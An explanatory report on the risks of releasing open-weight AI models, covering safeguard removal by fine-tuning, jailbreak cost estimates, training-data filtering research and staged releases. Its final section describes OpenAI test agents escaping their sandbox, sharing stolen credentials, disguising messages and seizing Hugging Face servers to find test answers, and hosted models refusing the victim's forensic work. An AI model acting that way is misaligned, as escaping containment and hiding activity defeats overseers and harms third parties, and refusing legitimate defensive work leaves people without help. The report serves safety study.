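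The supporters' case is strongest for the most powerful models, because controlling them gives a company or government the most power over everyone else. But governments are also least likely to let anyone publish these models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if officials consider Mythos-level models risky, "China will also not want them to be open". Open weights would then protect access to less powerful models, while a few companies and governments kept control of the strongest.

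## Safeguards that hosted services have and released weights lose

A company that hosts a model can check a request at several points and repair its safeguards when they fail. Most of these checks run outside the model, so people who download the weights don't get them. Developers of open-weight models have to rely mainly on safeguards built into the weights before release, and researchers have cheaply undone even the best of these. Hosted safeguards also fail, and some cost very little to bypass.

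### A harmful request to a hosted model

If someone asks GPT-6 Astra to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write code that breaks in through it, the response depends partly on who is asking, according to OpenAI's safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Security professionals can verify their identity and apply for a programme called Daybreak, which relaxes some limits. In a test that involved writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real, Astra completed 92% of the tasks with Daybreak access and 2.4% without it.

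On ordinary accounts, a fast classifier scans the conversation for anything related to hacking or to biological and chemical weapons. It passes whatever it flags to a slower model, which checks whether the response breaks OpenAI's rules. Astra itself is also trained to refuse such requests. On hacking prompts designed to get around refusals, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat its earlier models.

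If Astra starts to answer anyway, another classifier looks for warning signs in the network's internal activity. It can pause the text before the user sees it while a second system checks whether the content is harmful. For images, OpenAI uses two simpler checks, one on the request and one on the finished image.

OpenAI also looks at behaviour over time, because an attacker can split a harmful job into innocent-looking parts. Repeated attempts can lead to a review by software or staff, stricter refusals for that account and eventually a ban. When an attack gets through, OpenAI can repair the safeguards for everyone. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a round-the-clock response programme. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was one such repair. All these layers also stop some legitimate security work.

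### The same request to a downloaded model

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines faces only one of these obstacles, and can remove it.

| Step | Hosted closed model | Model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The developer decides who gets which abilities | None |
| Input filter | The developer runs it | Only if the user installs one |
| Trained refusal | Part of the model | Comes with the weights, but the user can remove it |
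| Output filter | The developer runs it | Only if the user installs one |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Account ban | The developer can close the account | There is no account to close |
| Later repair | Reaches every user | Reaches only users who install it |

Further training can remove a model's refusals at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

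A model's size offers some protection. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), argues that only well-resourced attackers can run and fine-tune the largest models, because doing so takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.ai, which releases such models, helped write the framework and benefits from this argument. The argument is fair for a model that needs at least a whole server, but only one group has to fine-tune it. That group can then share the altered copy, as the framework acknowledges.

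Renting an open-weight model from an independent host falls between the two columns of the table. The host can filter requests and close accounts, but a banned user can look for a less strict host or download the weights.

### What the developer can no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not replace the copies that people already had.

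The release of a model's weights permanently changes three things:

- The developer cannot see how people use the model. It can't spot a pattern of abuse or trace an attack back to a user. It also can't make sure that generated text and images carry a label, because users can remove the labelling software.
- The developer cannot repair existing copies. Honest users may install a corrected version, but an attacker who prefers the flawed one can keep it.
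- The developer cannot withdraw the model, even if hosting sites delete the files.

A developer that hosts a model sees only part of how it is used. A company that sells access through an API may know little about what its customers' customers are doing. OpenAI also promises some customers that it won't retain their data, so it can't always explain afterwards why its software stopped a task.

Developers can't repair or withdraw a model once its weights are public, which makes the decision to release it much more important. A hosted service can tighten imperfect safeguards after launch, but an open-weight model's safeguards have to be right at release. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set lower limits on dangerous abilities for models whose weights they plan to publish. Developers should also test what a model can do after an attacker has altered it. As far as Casper and colleagues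 know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer published such a test, with deliberately harmful fine-tuning, before release. How much harm an open-weight release adds depends on what attackers can already do with other models and tools.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned how to make a biological weapon, removing its refusals will not give users that knowledge. The main study of keeping such knowledge out of a model is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one model and removed texts related to biological threats from the data for others.

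The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms and kept any that contained fewer than two of them. This step kept more than 90% of the documents and took very little computing. The strictest version removed all the rest. A milder version used a small language model in the last stage of training to put harmless documents back. Running that model took 0.83% as much computing as the training.

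The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance, though their general knowledge didn't suffer. Next, they fine-tuned the models, as an attacker might, on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. This took 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with other safeguards, which typically fail within a few hundred steps.

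Filtering was clearly better than the alternatives in this test, but the attack still needed only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They add that an attacker would also need a suitable collection of texts and the skill to use it. Those may be bigger obstacles than the price, but nobody knows how much they would slow an attacker down.

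Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein models, which biologists use to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights of these models. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, at a cost of between $47 and $79 in rented computing in the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but it would have to be far higher to deter a determined group.

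A user can also give a filtered model the missing knowledge while using it. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that O'Brien and colleagues based on scientific papers when each question came with the summary of the relevant paper. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is so easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. That argument is convincing for single facts but less so for a long project, where a model could help by explaining many papers and how they fit together. Human experts search more effectively than beginners, and models trained on a subject may likewise search more effectively than models that were not, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models.

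Circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped models from using the supplied papers. It also worked well when combined with filtering. But no defence in the study stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the papers.

Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues report that it has done little to prevent general tendencies, such as toxic language, or to remove very narrow topics. One attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can help with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model trained without any material on software flaws would probably be worse at fixing them. This gap is serious because hacking is the danger that government testers have documented most clearly in recent open-weight models.

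### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make a model harder to retrain. They often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. But when others attack these methods, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The methods that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

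Starting earlier may help. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical texts out of the training data, then used some of those texts to push the model away from the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to bring the model back to the level of one trained on everything. The results for their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, were:

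| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then suppressing medical knowledge after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual medical terms | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering, with suppression throughout training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The third method comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Suppression throughout training was clearly the most durable, and its advantage grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. It only slightly reduced the model's general knowledge, but also made it somewhat worse at biology. Even this safeguard would take very little training to undo, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text in the original training run.

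Filtering alone looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models withstood 305 million tokens. But Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, a skill it can pick up quickly from examples, while *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions about a narrower subject. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

### Removable modules

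Filtering gives a developer one model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, even for users with a good reason to need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this called GRAM, which researchers at AE Studio, a technology company, worked on with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small group of units to each layer of the network for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers then mainly or only changes the virology units, and deleting them removes most of what the model learned about virology.

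In one experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the resulting model resisted harmful fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one. A single training run can produce all 16 combinations of the four modules, while filtering would need a separate run for each.

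With this method, a developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the full model on its own servers for vetted users only. In July, Anthropic's chief executive mentioned the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has little to gain commercially from making open ones safer to release. However, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

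The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. The researchers measured how well the models predict text but did not test whether they can help with a real task. Compared with ordinary models of the same size, larger models lost more of their ability in the removed subjects, but they still performed better in those subjects than smaller models did. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

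### How hosted safeguards fail

The protection that hosted services offer varies enormously. The research non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 to find out what it would cost to develop a "universal jailbreak", a reusable method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these estimates:

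| Hosted model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

By these estimates, breaking Grok's safeguards cost about as much as undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. A weakly protected hosted model may therefore be little harder to misuse than a carefully prepared open-weight one, although the hosted model's developer can fix the problem. FAR.AI's figures assume a low-effort attacker using its automated toolkit. For some models, an expert could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

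Specialists have broken even the best safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, quotes OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 as saying that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These findings are consistent with FAR.AI's result, because AISI's testers are experts and, before releasing the model, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they reported.

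Safeguards have improved where developers have worked on them. AISI found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. Davies reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. But developers concentrate on the worst dangers. Testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break, so better safeguards seem to come from deliberate work rather than general progress.

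Astra was harder to break than its predecessors, but its safeguards still had gaps. Four private companies looked for serious jailbreaks before its release and found none. OpenAI's own searches found some, which it fixed. In a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that when a model fails to refuse, its answers can vary considerably in how dangerous they are.

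An attacker may also get in through someone else's account. Trusted access makes this more tempting, because a stolen Daybreak account can do much more than an ordinary one. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use the programme's less restricted settings. Its safety document plans for stolen accounts but reports no actual cases. Attackers could also use fake accounts. Anthropic says Chinese developers used thousands of them to copy Claude's abilities. If that is right, identity checks that missed those accounts could also miss a few run by criminals.

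Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model without any of the outside safeguards. The developer could not monitor, repair or withdraw that copy, just as if it had published the weights. The theft might also stay secret, leaving defenders with no warning and no copy to study. OpenAI encrypts Astra's weights, limits who can reach them and monitors its systems for attempts to copy them out. It does not mention any successful theft in its safety document.

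Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data. Researchers have used these services to weaken refusals, as they have with open-weight models. A developer can inspect the training examples, but according to Casper and colleagues it still cannot reliably detect harmful ones that an attacker has disguised. Because the altered model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can still filter requests and answers, and can delete the model if it discovers the problem.

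### Accidental loss of safety

Many users lose safeguards without meaning to. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records could weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, widely used training examples had this effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after the researchers fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, but models trained on filtered data didn't regain the missing knowledge. Filtering therefore protects better against accidents than against attackers, who can choose what to train on.

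Organisations that host their own models also have to guard against mistakes by AI agents. OpenAI runs a separate system that reads Astra's reasoning, checks its actions for things the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files or sending private data elsewhere, and can pause or end the task. The system doesn't cover one of OpenAI's older APIs, and an agent may do damage before the system reacts. Someone running an agent on their own copy of Kimi K3 would have to set up something similar. Unlike an attacker, this user has good reason to use such safeguards, so it is worthwhile for developers to publish filters and monitoring tools with their weights even though anyone can switch them off.

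A flaw in a popular open-weight model can spread to every model built on it. Rakuten AI 3.0, for example, builds on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A flaw in a hosted model can also reach millions of people, as the GPT-4o update did, but OpenAI could undo that update for all of them. If researchers found a serious fault in Qwen, Alibaba could publish a corrected version, but the Sea-Lion team would probably have to repeat its own training and tests on the new weights. Organisations using Sea-Lion would then have to install the updated model, and some might never hear about the fault.

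## How to measure the added risk of releasing a model

Attackers can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, but this doesn't by itself mean that publishing the model makes the world more dangerous. If they could already get the same help elsewhere, the release adds little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging releases by their marginal risk:

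marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the probability of each kind of harm multiplied by its severity, summed over all kinds. If a release helps defenders more than attackers, its added risk is negative.

### What attackers can already do

The baseline for marginal risk is the harm expected without the release, and many disagreements about marginal risk are about what to include in that baseline. Existing open-weight models clearly belong in it, because attackers can remove their safeguards and run them just as they could with the new model. Closed models count only to the extent that attackers can misuse them. By FAR.AI's estimates, Grok 4.5's safeguards are so easy to break that nearly all of its abilities count, while Claude Fable 5's abilities count mainly for attackers with expert skills or a stolen account.

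A new open-weight model can add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one, because it may be much cheaper to run. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 always solved. Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, so an attacker with a fixed budget could attack about 45 times as many targets with DeepSeek.

Search engines and human experts are also part of the baseline. A model that only repeats a textbook adds nothing for someone who can find the textbook. But the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, a task a search engine can't do. Comparing a new model only with a search engine exaggerates its effect, because the attacker could also use older models. But few criminals know a virologist who would help them, so a comparison with an expert understates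 the effect.

The added risk also depends on the attacker. A state weapons programme already employs specialists, so a model that explains laboratory methods helps it less than it would help a novice. Zhang complains that developers often leave the attacker vague, and proposes that before testing they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

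### How small steps add up

Suppose existing tools cause 100 units of expected harm a year, and each new release raises the current level by 5%. Ten developers can each truthfully say that their model adds only 5%, but together they raise expected harm by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The last column of the table assumes that better defences cut harm by 3% after each release.

| Releases so far | Expected harm | Expected harm with improving defences |
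|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 102 |
| 5 | 128 | 110 |
| 10 | 163 | 120 |

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes setting a stable threshold for tolerable risk before measuring what any one release adds. A regulator could compare every release with the harm that was possible on a fixed date, or set an absolute limit on total harm. If the limit were 125 units and defences did not improve, the fifth release in the example would exceed it.

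Both versions are hard to apply. Nobody can measure total harm directly, so the limit has to apply to something testable, such as whether a model can complete a network attack unaided. Even then, it is easier to show by testing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Zhang notes that, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

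An absolute limit can also be unfair or futile. In the example, the fifth developer has to stop after adding about 6 units, even though the first four have already added nearly 22. If attackers can already misuse a closed model that exceeds the limit, blocking an equally capable open-weight model may protect nobody. A sensible policy would probably use marginal risk for common harms such as fraud, and an absolute limit for harms so severe that even a small chance is unacceptable.

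Moonshot AI has adopted a moving baseline for hacking ability. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. This policy would keep Moonshot from being the first to release a new hacking ability, but every advance by a competitor would raise the level of ability that Moonshot could release.

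### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse, then compared it with closed and open-weight models. Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

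OpenAI concluded that the release could add some biological capability. But Bengio and colleagues note that the altered versions did not reach the level the company classes as high, and OpenAI published the weights.

OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss was well designed because OpenAI tested the model an attacker could make, rather than the version it was about to release, and compared it with real alternatives. However, OpenAI chose the attacks, the tests and the danger threshold for a product it wanted to launch. The baseline for such comparisons can also shift as other developers publish models. Gpt-oss looked acceptable partly because DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published similar models, and neither company had reported a test of this kind.

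Casper and colleagues describe weaknesses in all such tests. The result of harmful fine-tuning depends heavily on the examples and settings the testers choose, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Most studies try only fine-tuning, although an attacker could also merge two models or delete some of a model's connections. A "worst-case" test therefore shows only the worst result its testers achieved in the time they had, while attackers can keep working on the same weights for years, with better tools.

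### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

British and American government institutes have tested several of the leading open-weight models of 2026, mainly for their ability to hack. Their results often come too late to affect the decision to release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, and was possible only because Moonshot had opened its API first.

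K3's added risk depends on which models it is compared with. NIST reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June, by 8 percentage points on ExploitBench (the attacks on Chrome described earlier) and by six steps in the simulated company network. K3 was a clear advance on what people could already download. But four closed models on public sale had also completed the whole attack. The best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten, while K3 succeeded in one. For an attacker who could get past those models' safeguards, K3 added little except privacy and perhaps a lower price.

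CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse harmful requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking questions, even when the testers used published jailbreaks. But it didn't refuse any of ten tasks to build a working exploit, apparently because the wording didn't sound criminal. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so an attacker could get at least this much help from it.

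Much less is known about biological risk. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. Neither the K3 assessment nor AISI's July comparison of open-weight models covered biology. This is a serious gap, because open-weight models are closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. On ExploitBench, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. A high score on science questions is a good reason to test whether a model can guide someone through dangerous laboratory work, though it doesn't show that the model can.

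Moonshot ran a rare test of how much a precaution reduced a model's abilities. It removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and practice tasks, then compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. According to The Indian Express, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test and the other version scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often, so filtering can have some effect on hacking as well as biology. But K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the growth of hacking ability without stopping it.

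### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published the risk framework mentioned in the previous section. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four factors together:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people run the model. Once the weights are public, this could be a hospital, a bank or a bedroom in any country.
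- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever might cause harm. Attackers range from ordinary users to organisations with the resources of an AI developer, and publishing the weights gives the model to all of them at once.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA or repairing software quickly.

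A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the model's capability together create more risk than society can absorb. An open-weight model lacks a hosted model's external safeguards, so Tse and colleagues would treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability. They also cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous capability when someone removes their safeguards. Developers of the largest open-weight models therefore need the widest safety margin.

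The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer an API while evaluating the weights |
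| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

If a developer discovers after publishing a model that it belongs in the red zone, hosting sites, software companies and governments have to limit the damage.

The framework is a useful checklist, and it rightly covers altered copies as well as the original model. But it doesn't specify how much lower the limits for open weights should be, so two developers could test the same model and put it in different zones. The resilience factor is also hard to apply to a worldwide release. Tse and colleagues say that the same model may be acceptable in one society and not in another, but the weights will reach both. Basing the calculation on the least prepared country would be safest.

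Tse and colleagues warn that small risks can accumulate and ask developers to review their thresholds periodically. However, they recommend only light checks for models well below the closed frontier. That frontier moves quickly, so a model with hacking skills that were at the frontier in 2026 could qualify for light checks in 2027.

Z.ai would benefit from this rule, since its models usually trail the best closed ones. It sells subscriptions and API access to these models. According to CAISI, its revenue was $105 million in 2025, and its Hong Kong market value was about $65 billion by July 2026. Strict tests could delay its products, but a respected framework could reassure customers and regulators. The company still accepted stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, against its immediate commercial interest.

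### GLM-5.3's staged release

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example of a careful release. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3*, its published description of the model, that hacking ability grew faster than it expected.

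Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, 22 points above Kimi K3, the best of the other open-weight models it listed, and 22 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with K3 is more relevant for most criminals, because Sol's safeguards are hard to break. Compared with K3, GLM-5.3 added a good deal of risk, and certainly more than K3 had added a few weeks earlier.

Accounts of GLM-5.3's staged release differ. Tse and colleagues say vetted security partners tried the model first, then Z.ai widened access and opened the API, and finally it released the weights. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists paid subscriptions and the API as available at launch. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says Z.ai reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. Most likely, ordinary customers could use a restricted version from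 the start.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably make cyberattacks a much greater threat. Neither was a neutral observer, since Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai and OpenAI competes with Z.ai.

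*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be overstated, because Kimi K3 never took full control of its target in the ExploitBench tests. But GLM-5.3 scored much higher on the same benchmark, so Kimi K3's result is weak reassurance about it, and Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Hugging Face has recorded more than 410,000 downloads in a single month since Z.ai published the weights.

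### What a delay buys

A delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models "preparation time" for this reason. If a software project has a repair ready on the first day and half of the remaining users install it every two weeks, a two-week delay halves the number of exposed users, and a six-week delay leaves an eighth of them. But if the project needs three weeks to write the repair, a two-week delay protects nobody from that flaw.

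Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model, a short delay by this standard. Z.ai and its partners had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. news.baeke.info (2026) reports that 2,383 of them were still secret at the announcement, normally a sign that the projects hadn't finished fixing them. The projects would have had to fix about 170 flaws a day to finish before the weights came out, and users would then have had to install the fixes. The delay probably helped with the most urgent flaws but left most of the others unfixed.

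Organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview had been able to look for flaws with a stronger tool since April. Z.ai's delay lengthened their four-month head start by about a tenth. The delay was more useful to Z.ai's security partners if they had no such access, and of little use to a hospital that had neither a capable model nor staff to install patches.

A developer can also use the time to learn about its own model. Casper and colleagues recommend opening access gradually so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before it loses control of the model. This works only if the developer is willing to change its plans. Z.ai announced the two-week period in advance, which suggests that it expected to publish the weights regardless of the test results. A delay offers more protection if it lasts until the model passes a stated test, rather than ending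 on a stated date.

Some delays in releasing weights have little to do with safety. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after its API launch, and K3.1 Pro's after 12 days, so Z.ai's safety delay was only two or three days longer than Moonshot's usual gap. Until the weights are released, the developer is normally the only company selling access to the model, which gives it a commercial reason to wait.

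Delaying a release achieves nothing if attackers can already download an equally capable model, or if another developer publishes one during the delay. It also does little against dangers that take longer to prepare for than the delay lasts. Two weeks may be enough to fix a web browser that updates itself, but not to replace old hospital equipment or develop a vaccine. In July 2026 Semafor argued that Chinese open-weight models couldn't yet do much damage, and that governments should prepare for ones that could. GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks later, so the advice was sound, but governments had less time to follow it than the article implied.

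## Whether wide access helps defenders, researchers and auditors

Publishing a model's weights can also help people who protect computer systems, study models or check them for faults. In the best-known example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a leading website for sharing open-weight models, in July 2026. Hosted models refused to help the company investigate, so it used an open-weight one.

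### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began as a test at OpenAI, which wanted to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unusually persistent research model that it never meant to release. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, as 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a real software flaw into a working attack. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI had weakened their refusals and switched off its usual classifiers (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet connection and could install software only through Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages.

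In its August technical report, OpenAI describes how the agents left each other messages in Artifactory, shared login credentials and used previously unknown flaws in the program to reach the internet. They then searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, and others uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's computers run their commands. Within 13 hours of running code on a single machine, the agents had administrator control over several groups of servers. The figure of 700 in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and reviewed the incident.

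| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags the agents' activity, but staff let the test continue | |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over Artifactory, shut it down, block the flaw and resume testing | |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw | |
| 10–13 July | Nobody notices the attack | Agents get in and take control of servers, and staff shut them out |
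| 16 July | | The company announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | The company confirms that the credentials match its own findings |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models did it | |

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test. According to OpenAI, the agents also copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for security chiefs, says on the website of the security training organisation SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure during the clean-up because it could not tell leftover test code from real hacking tools.

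### What the open-weight model did

Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by the agents. Most had failed, but investigators had to work out which had succeeded. The company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

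The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company used a compressed version of the model to decode messages that the agents had disguised. Decoding them revealed four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs. This mattered because a company can only replace the passwords and keys it knows were stolen. Hugging Face says AI analysis did in hours what would normally take days.

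The incident is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders. OpenAI's agents were running without the usual safeguards, while Hugging Face, the company they attacked, could not get help from the hosted models it tried. Willison adds that Fable 5 wouldn't even proofread an article about the attack. But the refusals had a reason, as CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers have tricked models by pretending to do defensive work. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access after the attack, so a hosted model might have done the job if the two companies had arranged this earlier. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need it.

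Another benefit was privacy, since the logs contained credentials and other sensitive data, none of which left Hugging Face's systems during the analysis.

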